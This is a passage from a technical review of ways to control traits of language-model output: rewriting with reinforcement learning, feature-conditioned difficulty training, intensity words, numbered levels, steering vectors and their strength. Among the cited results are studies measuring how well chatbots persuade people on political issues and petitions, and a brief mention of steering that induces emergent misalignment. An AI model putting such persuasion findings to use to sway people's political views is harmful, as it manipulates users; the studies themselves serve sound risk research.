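They also had the model write several rewrites, scored them all and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the small Llama model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single attempt. So the model can produce good rewrites, but rarely on the first try. Further gains take much more computation, because each doubling of attempts, up to 128, reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a quick way to score every attempt.

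Finally, they trained the small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using steering error as the penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed one of the two. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests on new texts.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
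| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training mostly corrected how much the model changed texts. Leaving a text alone gives a miscalibration of 1, and the untrained model did little better than that. It copied the text unchanged on 13% of the requests, which the trained model never did. The share of sideways movement stayed about the same, but the trained model changes texts much more, so its rewrites probably contain more unwanted change in total.

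The penalty had to include both parts of the error, miscalibration and orthogonality. Penalizing only miscalibration raised orthogonality to 0.366. Penalizing only orthogonality lowered it to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, which is worse than copying the text.

Chang and colleagues also see signs that training separated the two qualities. They asked the model to change both, and the gap in orthogonality between requests that followed the usual pairing and requests that went against it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. The smaller gap overstates the improvement, because it came mainly from a worse figure for requests that followed the pairing, which went from 0.216 to 0.322. The figure for requests that went against it barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

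### Training on measured features

Language teachers often grade difficulty with the CEFR, a European scale with six levels from A1 for beginners to C2. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer dial, built for an app in which schoolchildren practice English conversation. The model plays a character and must reply naturally while carrying out a small task, such as asking Anna if she can ride a bike.

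To get training examples, the researchers had a model write six replies to each conversation, one for each CEFR level. The replies might not match their intended levels, so rather than rely on the labels, the researchers measured 11 features of each reply and put those numbers in the prompt. The features included length, the share of simple words, the depth of grammatical structure and four readability scores. An example with 18 words specified in its prompt therefore has a reply of 18 words. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on about 100,000 such examples. They then trained them further to make good replies more likely than ones that had the wrong features or failed at the task.

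The difficulty score is the average of all 11 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. "Thank you for coming, Lily. Do you like meat?" scores 0.08. In a version that scores 0.81, the speaker praises Lily for gracing the kitchen with her presence and asks, "do you have an affinity for meat?"

To use the dial, they set all 11 features to the same level. The table compares their better model, a Qwen model, with the same base model trained on CEFR labels.

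| Requested difficulty | Average score | CEFR level | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.07 | A1 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | A2 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | B1 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | B2 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | C1 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | C2 | 0.68 |

The dial trained on features has a targeting error of about 0.05 and can reach a much wider range than CEFR labels, where the step from A1 to A2 changed almost nothing. Its replies at the same setting also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.083, compared with 0.155 for CEFR labels.

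The comparison favors the new method, because the difficulty score consists of the same features that the model learned to match. But the score also agreed closely with three experts who compared 100 replies in pairs. Its correlation with their combined judgment was 0.950, slightly higher than the experts' average correlation of 0.935. Xu and colleagues warn that the score would need changes before anyone used it on essays or other reading material.

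The dial works less well at its lowest setting, 0.0, where 87% of the replies were natural and completed the task, compared with at least 95% at every other setting. Some tasks need more than very simple language. One requires the character to like drawing mountains because they look beautiful, and to ask what Tom thinks about drawing at the park. The CEFR model succeeded 96% of the time at A1, but its A1 replies were no easier than the other model's at 0.2, where the success rate was 95%. The failures therefore seem to come from asking for very easy language, not from the training method.

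The models controlled length better than any other feature, but leaving it out of the training slightly widened the range and made the difficulty more consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that a word limit can keep a reply from completing its task. Leaving out the share of simple words worsened the results most.

### Why length and difficulty move together

The usual formula for reading difficulty doesn't include the length of the text. Chang and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

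$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Doubling a text's length by adding sentences of the same kind doesn't change its grade. Length and difficulty move together because of how people write. Experts usually make more points and add more qualifications, which takes longer sentences and more technical words, while authors writing for beginners leave things out. A model that learns from such texts is likely to pick up the pairing. Simpler text can also be longer, as in the "meta-reason" example, because explaining a hard word takes space.

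Whether the extra length is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Most of the people who tried Panigrahi and August's slider wanted a shorter text when they lowered the complexity, but a teacher who needs an easy and a hard version of the same 200-word passage would want the length to stay fixed. Chang and colleagues count every unrequested change as an error, which is fair when the prompt tells the model to change nothing else, but harsh when the user asks only for a text that is harder to read.

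Some changes are almost always faults because users wouldn't expect them from the dial's name. A developer who turns up verbosity may well want more comments in a program, and perhaps more options, but has no reason to expect the program to produce the same random numbers on every run.

A designer can also avoid the question by giving users separate controls. Xu and colleagues' model accepts a different value for each of its 11 features, so a teacher could in principle ask for complicated grammar with simple words. They point out this possibility, but they set all the features to the same level when they tested the dial.

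## Intensity words and numbered levels in prompts

People mostly adjust chatbots by typing phrases like "slightly more formal" or "much shorter", and developers can also write a level such as "formality: 2/7" into a prompt. These dials work only as well as the model can translate the everyday meaning of a word or number into an amount.

### Ten words for "more"

Tabach tested intensity words on a task with a numeric output, so no judge model had to estimate the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, managed an invented staffing plan in which architects divide their time among three tasks. Tabach instructed the model that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten intensity words, such as "slightly" or "drastically", to indicate how much more. The model responded by calling a software tool with the new share of time for innovation.

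The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in each of their 30 runs. "Moderately", which ought to be stronger, gave 45%. Tabach suggests it may have worked as a call for restraint, as in "keep it moderate". The five strongest words gave between 60% and 70%, with "dramatically" and "drastically" both at 70%.

The prompt in this part of the experiment left out how much time already went to innovation, which makes weak words like "slightly more" hard to obey. A slight increase from 10% might be 12%, while one from 50% might be 55%. Without a starting figure, the model may simply have guessed 50%.

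The bunching does not depend on the sampling temperature. Half of the 6,620 runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model almost always picks the most probable token, and half used 0.7, which allows more variety. The runs at 0.7 produced six distinct medians, compared with five at 0, and the order was about as good.

### The same word at different starting points

In 6,000 of the runs, the prompt stated the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%, and then asked for an increase. When the starting share was low, the words worked much better than they had in prompts that didn't state a starting share. When innovation started at 10% or less, the rank correlation between the strength of the word and the new share was above 0.91. At 0% and 5%, the stronger words produced shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones.

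The gap closed as the starting share rose. At 50% it was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words gave 80%.

Some narrowing is sensible, because a nearly full schedule leaves less to add. But at 75%, the choice of word made no difference, even though the model still had room to go higher. When it started from 89%, it went up to about 91% for "drastically", so from 75% it could have answered "slightly" with 77% and "drastically" with 90%.

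At 89%, the dial failed in a different way. The five weakest words still produced a small increase every time, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs at temperature 0. The model replied in text instead of calling the tool, typically pointing out that the shares have to add up to 100%. A user who switched from "moderately" to "considerably" to get more innovation would have got no increase. "Dramatically" failed in 29 of 30 runs, but "drastically" failed in only two. Tabach thinks that "drastically" works like "as much as possible", which the model can always attempt, while "considerably" means a large increase that no longer fits.

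Tabach also reports that the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the results as the word did. This comparison makes the words look weaker than they are because it uses the final share of time, not the change. Even if "slightly" always added 5 points and "drastically" always added 15, most of the variation in the final share would come from the starting points, which run from 0% to 89%. For starting shares up to 25%, the word explains about five times as much of the variation as the starting share. The identical answers at 75% and the missing ones at 89% are better evidence that context can override the word.

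Even the roundness of the starting number may have affected the model's answers. The model tended to give round answers from round starting points such as 25% and uneven ones from 18% or 32%. Tabach noticed this by eye and did not test it.

The experiment covers one small model, one invented task and only requests for increases. Tabach also devised the order of the words, drawing on a standard English grammar. Of these words, only "slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly" appear in the grammar's lists, and no survey has checked the full order with people. Many people might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same, in which case giving them the same number is correct. The result at 75% is harder to defend this way, since hardly anyone would think "slightly" and "drastically" mean the same.

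### Fitting the words to the model

A developer can test which phrases produce which amounts of a trait instead of relying on their dictionary meanings. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2024 for ten levels each of anger, happiness, formality, conciseness and ease of understanding. They compared a universal list, which ran from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely", with lists they had picked for each model and trait from 20 candidates, using a separate set of questions.

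The universal list did much worse. With GPT-4, its average distance from the intended level was about twice as large for anger and nine times as large for conciseness.

The best phrases also differed between models. For level 3 of formality, on a scale from 0 to 9, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and apparently "neutral" for Llama 2 70B (the paper prints it as "neural"). Phrases that suited two models were not always in the same order for both. When Zhou and colleagues chose phrases for GPT-4 from the results of the other models, GPT-4's errors rose for all five traits.

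These models are old, and newer ones may differ less in how they respond to "a little bit". But the odd result for "moderately" comes from a late-2025 model, so a company that builds a slider out of hidden phrases should probably choose the phrases again whenever it changes the model.

### One numbered level at a time

Numbered levels at least have a clear order, because 3 out of 4 is more than 2 out of 4. The model still has to infer how funny a text at 2 out of 4 should be.

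The numbered levels that Zhang and colleagues compared with their slider had a weak effect. With Qwen3-8B, each step up the seven-point scale raised the judge's rating by an average of 0.32 points, about half as much as the slider did. At that rate, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raises the rating by about two points out of a possible six.

Labroo and colleagues found that asking for a higher numbered level of a trait usually produced a text with more of that trait. Their prompts asked for a level such as 1/4 and explained that 0/4 means the trait is absent and 4/4 means it is as strong as possible. They tested six traits on three models with public weights (Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B). The models wrote short arguments for a claim, continued stories, and wrote descriptions from small pieces of data, with 75 inputs for each task. GPT-4.1 then compared the five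 versions of each text in pairs.

The table shows the rank correlation between the requested and the judged order, averaged over the three tasks. Each cell gives the correlation first for prompts that set only that trait, then for prompts that also set another trait at a random level.

| Trait (other trait in the prompt) | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (persuasiveness) | 0.77 → 0.35 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
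| Persuasiveness (humor) | 0.83 → 0.54 | 0.98 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.88 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.86 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.78 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 → 0.84 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.53 → 0.07 | 0.73 → 0.55 |

With one trait in the prompt, Gemma and Qwen got the order nearly right for every trait except clarity. Llama was less reliable, and smaller models did even worse. For humor in arguments, the correlation was 0.46 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and 0.38 for a Phi model with 3.8 billion.

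Levels can be in the right order but unevenly spaced. In one set of sample arguments about online privacy, Llama's version at humor level 0 has no jokes. The level 1 version already describes internet users as wearing neon signs and technology companies as nightclub bouncers, and level 2 reuses the neon sign. Most of the change seems to come between levels 0 and 1, but a judge that only compares pairs could still rank all five texts correctly.

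The persuasiveness sample has the opposite problem, because the text changes little between levels. All five versions begin with nearly the same sentence and make much the same points about data breaches. Level 4 mainly adds more emphatic language and a call to action. Level 0 is also a strange request, since it asks for an argument in favor of a claim with no persuasiveness at all.

Clarity was the weakest dial by far. Llama's correlation for arguments was −0.02, so the number in the prompt had no consistent effect on how the arguments ranked. Gemma's was 0.92 for stories but only 0.15 for descriptions of data. Labroo and colleagues don't explain this. One likely reason is that developers train models to write clearly, so a request for no clarity goes against that training. Another is that the descriptions are very short. One has to be built from a person's name and a team's name, which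 leaves little to make more or less clear. The judge, GPT-4.1, may also have ranked clarity poorly. The human check included only three of its clarity rankings, too few to tell.

### Two numbered levels in one prompt

Adding a second trait lowered the average correlation for every trait and every model in the table. The correlation for Llama's control of humor in descriptions of data fell from 0.73 to 0.17, one of the largest drops. Qwen's fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 on the same task, which could be due to chance according to the researchers' test. The correlation for Qwen's control of persuasiveness fell more clearly, from 0.99 to 0.83.

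Most of the drop in correlation came from having a second instruction in the prompt at all, rather than from its random level. Random levels could have lowered the correlation if, for example, the judge took a more persuasive text for a less funny one, but Llama's correlation for humor in descriptions was still only 0.31 when the prompts held persuasiveness at one level.

Another of Llama's privacy arguments suggests a possible cause. With persuasiveness set to 3, the version at humor level 0 compares life online to an episode of "Big Brother" without the prize money, although level 0 had been entirely serious when humor was the only trait in the prompt. If the lowest level already contains jokes, the five versions differ less and are harder to put in order. This is one example, though, and the correlations don't show whether the range of humor shrank in general or the model mixed up the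 levels.

Clarity and politeness interfered with each other in some cases but not others. Gemma's control of clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when politeness was added to the prompt, and in descriptions the order of the clarity levels became slightly reversed. Llama controlled politeness in arguments equally well with or without clarity in the prompt.

Labroo and colleagues chose traits that language research treats as distinct, so a user could reasonably want a text that is both very formal and not at all assertive. They point out that their result doesn't depend on whether the traits are separate inside the model, because someone who sets two dials expects both to work. Still, some of these requests may also be hard for a human writer, since a single sentence about a person's team has little room for both humor and persuasion.

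Interference may also partly explain the low figure for Qwen3-8B, because Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of preferences. Larger models may be less prone to interference, but the biggest model in the main experiment by Labroo and colleagues has only 14 billion weights, and they leave larger ones to later work. Until someone runs the same test on larger models, a developer who puts two sliders into an app should test them together.

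### Persuading a judge and persuading people

GPT-4.1 ranks arguments by how persuasive the text looks. Finding out whether a higher-ranked argument changes more minds requires testing it on people. Two studies, each with two large experiments, measured how different instructions to a model affected the people who talked to it. Neither used numbered levels, so they don't test a persuasiveness dial directly, but they show how hard it would be to build one that controls how much the model persuades people.

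Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue about a higher minimum wage or about college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Some chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and others had a prompt to persuade with information. That prompt had added 2.26 percentage points to the effect in an earlier study by another group. The table shows results from the first of two experiments, with 12,988 participants. The figures are the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

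| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 or 1.2 points, so the small gains for the first three models could easily be chance. The loss for GPT-4.1 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. From both experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive and the GPT models much less so. An app that used this prompt as its "more persuasive" setting would have been less persuasive for users whose requests went to GPT-4.1.

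The results depend as much on the outcome measured as on the model. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. In conversations of about seven minutes, a model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. A control group talked with a model about something neutral.

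The second experiment compared eight instructions. One was to give information about the issue. Others focused on emotion, the regret people might feel later, or a concrete plan for acting, and one let the model combine all the techniques. Participants' answers afterward suggest that the models followed the instructions, because each single technique tended to score highest on the feeling or thought it was meant to produce.

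All eight instructions made people 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Their effects on support for the petition differed much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The information instruction was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. In the first experiment, too, it had a much larger effect on support than randomly generated prompts did (0.20 versus 0.07), but about the same effect on signing.

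Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of effect across the eight instructions, but this is weak evidence that they are unrelated. With only eight points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and the effects on signing varied so little that a correlation would have been hard to detect. The result for the information instruction is firmer because it appeared in both experiments.

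Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Before testing whether a "persuasiveness" dial works, a developer would have to decide what it should increase and for whom, and couldn't decide either from a judge's ranking of the texts.

These participants were all paid, and signing a petition is a low-stakes decision, so the effects might be smaller among people who could close the chat window or when the stakes are higher.

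### Numbered levels and a model's activations

A number in a prompt can also change what happens inside a model without changing the text it writes. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 models with public weights to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. The prompt specified how intensely to think about it, from 1 to 4 "out of 4".

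The researchers had already found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to bread, much as a developer would for a steering vector. They measured how far the activations went in that direction as the model copied the sentence. They repeated this with ten concepts and 50 sentences, and computed the rank correlation between the requested intensity and how far the activations went in the concept's direction.

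The correlation ranged from 0.35 for gpt-oss-120b to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and was at least 0.70 for 19 of the 25 models. So for most of them the number worked as a dial on the activations, at least in terms of order. The figures are probably slightly high, because Kowalski and colleagues measured each model at the layer with the best ordering.

The word "intensely" worked less consistently than the numbers. Asking the model to "think intensely" about the concept, rather than just think about it, strengthened the concept's trace in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no clear effect on average in Gemma 3 27B, and weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how they represent adverbs like "intensely", which would fit the trouble Zhou and colleagues had moving phrases from one model to another.

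These results don't show that numbered levels control what a model writes, because the task required the model to copy the same sentence at every intensity, and the researchers discarded runs with copying errors. Llama 3.1 8B had a perfect score on this task. The related Llama 3.2 11B was the weakest of the three main models when Labroo and colleagues asked for numbered levels of humor or formality. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a model that keeps four levels in order internally may still fail to write four recognizably different texts.

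## What raising the strength of a steering vector does

A steering vector changes a model's activations directly, so its effect doesn't depend on how the model reads a word or number in the prompt. In symbols, the vector v is the model's average activations on text with the trait, μ₊, minus its average on text without it, μ₋, and software adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

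The dial is the steering strength, α.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how the steering strength α should affect a model simple enough to analyze exactly. The model's vocabulary is divided into concepts that don't overlap, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept. The model stores a list of activations for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every next token. It then converts the scores to probabilities, which match the training data perfectly.

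Real text mixes concepts, and no fixed list of words makes up a concept like joy. But the simplifications lead to an exact formula. Because the scores come from a single multiplication, adding αv to the activations adds α times a fixed amount to each token's score. That amount is the difference between the token's average score in the contexts with the concept (P) and in those without it (N). In a perfectly trained model the scores are log-probabilities, up to a constant, so for each token z the amount is

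$$M(z) = \operatorname*{avg}_{c\in P}\,\log p(z\mid c) \;-\; \operatorname*{avg}_{c\in N}\,\log p(z\mid c)$$

and the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

The enthusiasm slider uses similar arithmetic, but it computes a new shift for every token the model generates, while a steering vector applies the same shift in every context.

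Suppose a developer steers toward joy and only three words can come next. In this invented example, "happy" has a probability of 0.2 and an M of 1, "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.1 and an M of 2, and "tired" has a probability of 0.7 and an M of 0.

| α | happy | ecstatic | tired | happy or ecstatic | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
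| 2 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.61 |

The probability of a joyful word rises at every step, but "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at 0.4 and rises as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Just before α reaches 1, the average passes 1, which is the M of "happy", and the probability of "happy" starts to fall.

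Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that it keeps rising for tokens with the highest M and keeps falling for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The peak's position also depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

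The probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with α, in an S-shaped curve. The steps on a dial for joy would therefore have unequal effects. In the example, the first step adds 35 percentage points and the third adds 8. A developer can even out the steps by measuring the curve, as Jin and colleagues did. The probability of other concepts can fall steadily or, if they contain none of the most extreme tokens, fall toward both ends of the dial. According to the paper's text, such a concept returns to its unsteered level, but the theorem's formula gives it a probability of zero.

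The remaining result is about cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small α, the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

where the bar means an average over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. A little steering therefore costs almost nothing, and doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the cost. In the example, going from 0 to 1 costs 0.28 and adds 35 points of joy, while going from 2 to 3 costs 1.38 and adds 8.

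Steering necessarily makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but some of the rise in cross-entropy is the intended effect, because a user who asks for joyful writing wants it to differ from ordinary text.

### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million weights to Qwen3-8B. They steered each model toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They made each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 others.

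Single tokens mostly behaved as predicted. The researchers tracked the tokens that were most likely at a very high strength. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The tracked tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text had the predicted U shape around α = 0. When the researchers steered a model toward evil, its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell as strength increased. The drop in MMLU score is better evidence of harm than cross-entropy, because someone who wants a sinister tone still wants correct answers.

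At very high strengths, real models depart from the simple formula because they rescale their activations before computing the scores. Once αv is large enough, it outweighs everything else in the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-token probabilities then stop depending on the prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off.

The results for whole concepts were less regular. At each strength, the researchers generated 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. They call the prediction of an S-shaped curve "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves for lying were more irregular than those for joy. In some cases the concept became less common over part of the range of strengths, because a punctuation mark had become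 the most likely token.

The judge caused some of the irregularities. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. At low strengths the model wrote words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise. The original prompt also instructed the judge to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score on these curves doesn't mean the text was usable.

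Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the setting that makes the concept most present in the output while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

### Personality sliders and the excluded settings

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) used a limit of this kind in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They built steering vectors for the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. For each vector, they trained a simple classifier to tell high-trait from low-trait text by the model's activations, and used the classifier's weights instead of subtracting averages. The steered model, Llama 3 8B, responded in short sentences to the 44 statements of a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

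For the three traits that Hoppe and colleagues tested one at a time, the score rose steadily with steering strength. But they left out every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a 50% rise in perplexity means cross-entropy rises by about 0.41. In the three-word example, the same cutoff would limit the strength to about 1.2, where the chance of a joyful word is 71%.

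The exclusion is reasonable for a product, because a developer can end the slider where the text gets bad. But Hoppe and colleagues show only the settings that passed, so their curves show that more strength gives more of the trait only while perplexity stays under the limit. A reader can't tell whether the trait scores kept rising at higher strengths, where a reversal is most likely. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured a reversal of this kind in the model OLMo-2-7B. The effect of one vector rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, after the output had stopped being coherent. Pinto also left this case out of the main results, but published the whole curve.

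They also describe the relationship as linear, which doesn't follow from a steady rise.

The cutoff allows a fair amount of damage. In their main test, Hoppe and colleagues combined three sliders to make the model more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable.

| | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
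| Vectors trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

Vectors trained separately interfered with one another, nearly tripling perplexity and barely changing the traits. Training each new vector partly on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted worked much better, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. Perplexity still rose by 46%, just inside the limit. The answers were also very short, so the test couldn't show whether longer text would stay coherent.

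### How quality breaks down

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on the more practical task of summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers. The study covered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, steered at strengths from −5 to 5 toward a topic, positive sentiment, simpler language or toxicity.

The four dials behaved differently. In Llama 8B, sentiment rose steadily over the whole range. Focus on a chosen topic increased up to a strength of 2, though it changed little between −1 and 1. It was lower at 5 because the text had broken down. Toxicity barely changed until a strength of about 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

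Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The summaries first included invented facts that fit the steered trait. For example, a summary steered toward positive sentiment might report a happy event that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, the summaries became repetitions of words linked to the trait. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, probably because simpler wording doesn't require different events. A test of sentiment and fluency could miss this fault in a sentiment dial, because the invented sentences read well.

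Steering had mostly small side effects on the other measured traits, except that steering Qwen 32B toward toxicity also made its summaries more negative. Steering for sentiment didn't noticeably change toxicity.

Larger models kept their quality at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, but they also lost coherence at higher strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports coherence scores for Qwen3.5-27B with vectors added at its first 16 layers. At a strength of 1, all 313 responses scored above 50 out of 100. At 3, only 63 did, and at 5, only 4. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested the similar Qwen3.6-27B and found that as strength increased, cross-entropy rose and the judge's coherence scores fell.

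The numbers on these dials aren't comparable across studies. A strength of 3 ruined most of the Qwen responses, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran some of their tests at 200. The effect of a given number depends on the length of the vector and on how many layers and tokens the software adds it to.

Raising the strength can also make a model less useful without adding much of the trait. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B's attention queries, which the model uses to select the earlier tokens it draws on. Across four tasks, more strength raised the target score slightly, while general usefulness fell quickly and steadily. The paper's method, which limits how far steering can pull attention away from important tokens, had a slightly lower maximum effect but kept most of the usefulness.

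For some methods, strength may be the wrong thing to adjust. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that scales part of the attention mechanism instead of adding a vector. Raising the scaling factor produced almost the whole effect at once, while steering more layers increased the effect smoothly. The experiment measured changes in the model's activations, not its text, so steering more layers may not change the text as smoothly.

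### Steering compared with prompting

Strong steering damages the text, so a developer needs a reason to choose it over an instruction in the prompt. Braun and colleagues compared steering and prompting on news summaries by Llama 1B, using prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. In this table, sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and a higher topic score means more focus on the chosen topic.

| | Sentiment | Topic |
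|---|---|---|
| Steering, −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 |
| Steering, −1 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Discouraging prompt | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Steering, 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Steering, 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

A strength of 1 had about the same effect as a sentence in the prompt, and a strength of 2 had a much larger effect. For readability, prompting did as well as steering or better. Larger models followed prompts much more closely, and in those models the two methods gave about equal control. Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. For large models, there is therefore little reason to choose steering alone, except that it offers a continuous range while the prompts in this test had only three settings.

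Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination did more damage than steering alone at any given strength, so its benefit comes from working at a lower strength.

Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off for any token where the activations already showed more of the trait than the average training example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

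### Specific instructions

Steering does much worse when the request is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the SteerEval benchmark, which has three levels of detail. At the first level, the model must express a general trait such as autonomy. The second level also specifies how to express it, for example by describing decisions as one's own choice. The third requires exact wording, such as the term "self-authored".

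A judge scored each response from 0 to 4 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The combined score is low if any of the three is low. The table shows averages for Gemma-2-9B over the benchmark's three subjects: personality, sentiment and language features.

| Method | General trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
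| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives 2.76 and 0.07 for the difference method at the first and last levels, which leads to the same conclusion. Steering worked as well as prompting at the first level. At the third, the ordinary steering vector did no better than no steering. RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers, kept some control but did much worse than prompting.

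The researchers had chosen the best strength on separate examples, so too little strength doesn't explain the failure. In a further test on Qwen-2.5-7B, more strength generally raised the concept score, but beyond some point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths. The gains were smaller and less consistent for the more specific requests. In some examples, steering strong enough to spoil the answer still didn't produce the required wording.

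The comparison favors prompting because a prompt can contain the required word, which the model then only has to repeat. A vector made by averaging whole sets of answers probably captures their general character better than it captures any one phrase. This limitation matters less for a warmth dial than for a dial meant to add a particular greeting.

### The same strength on different inputs

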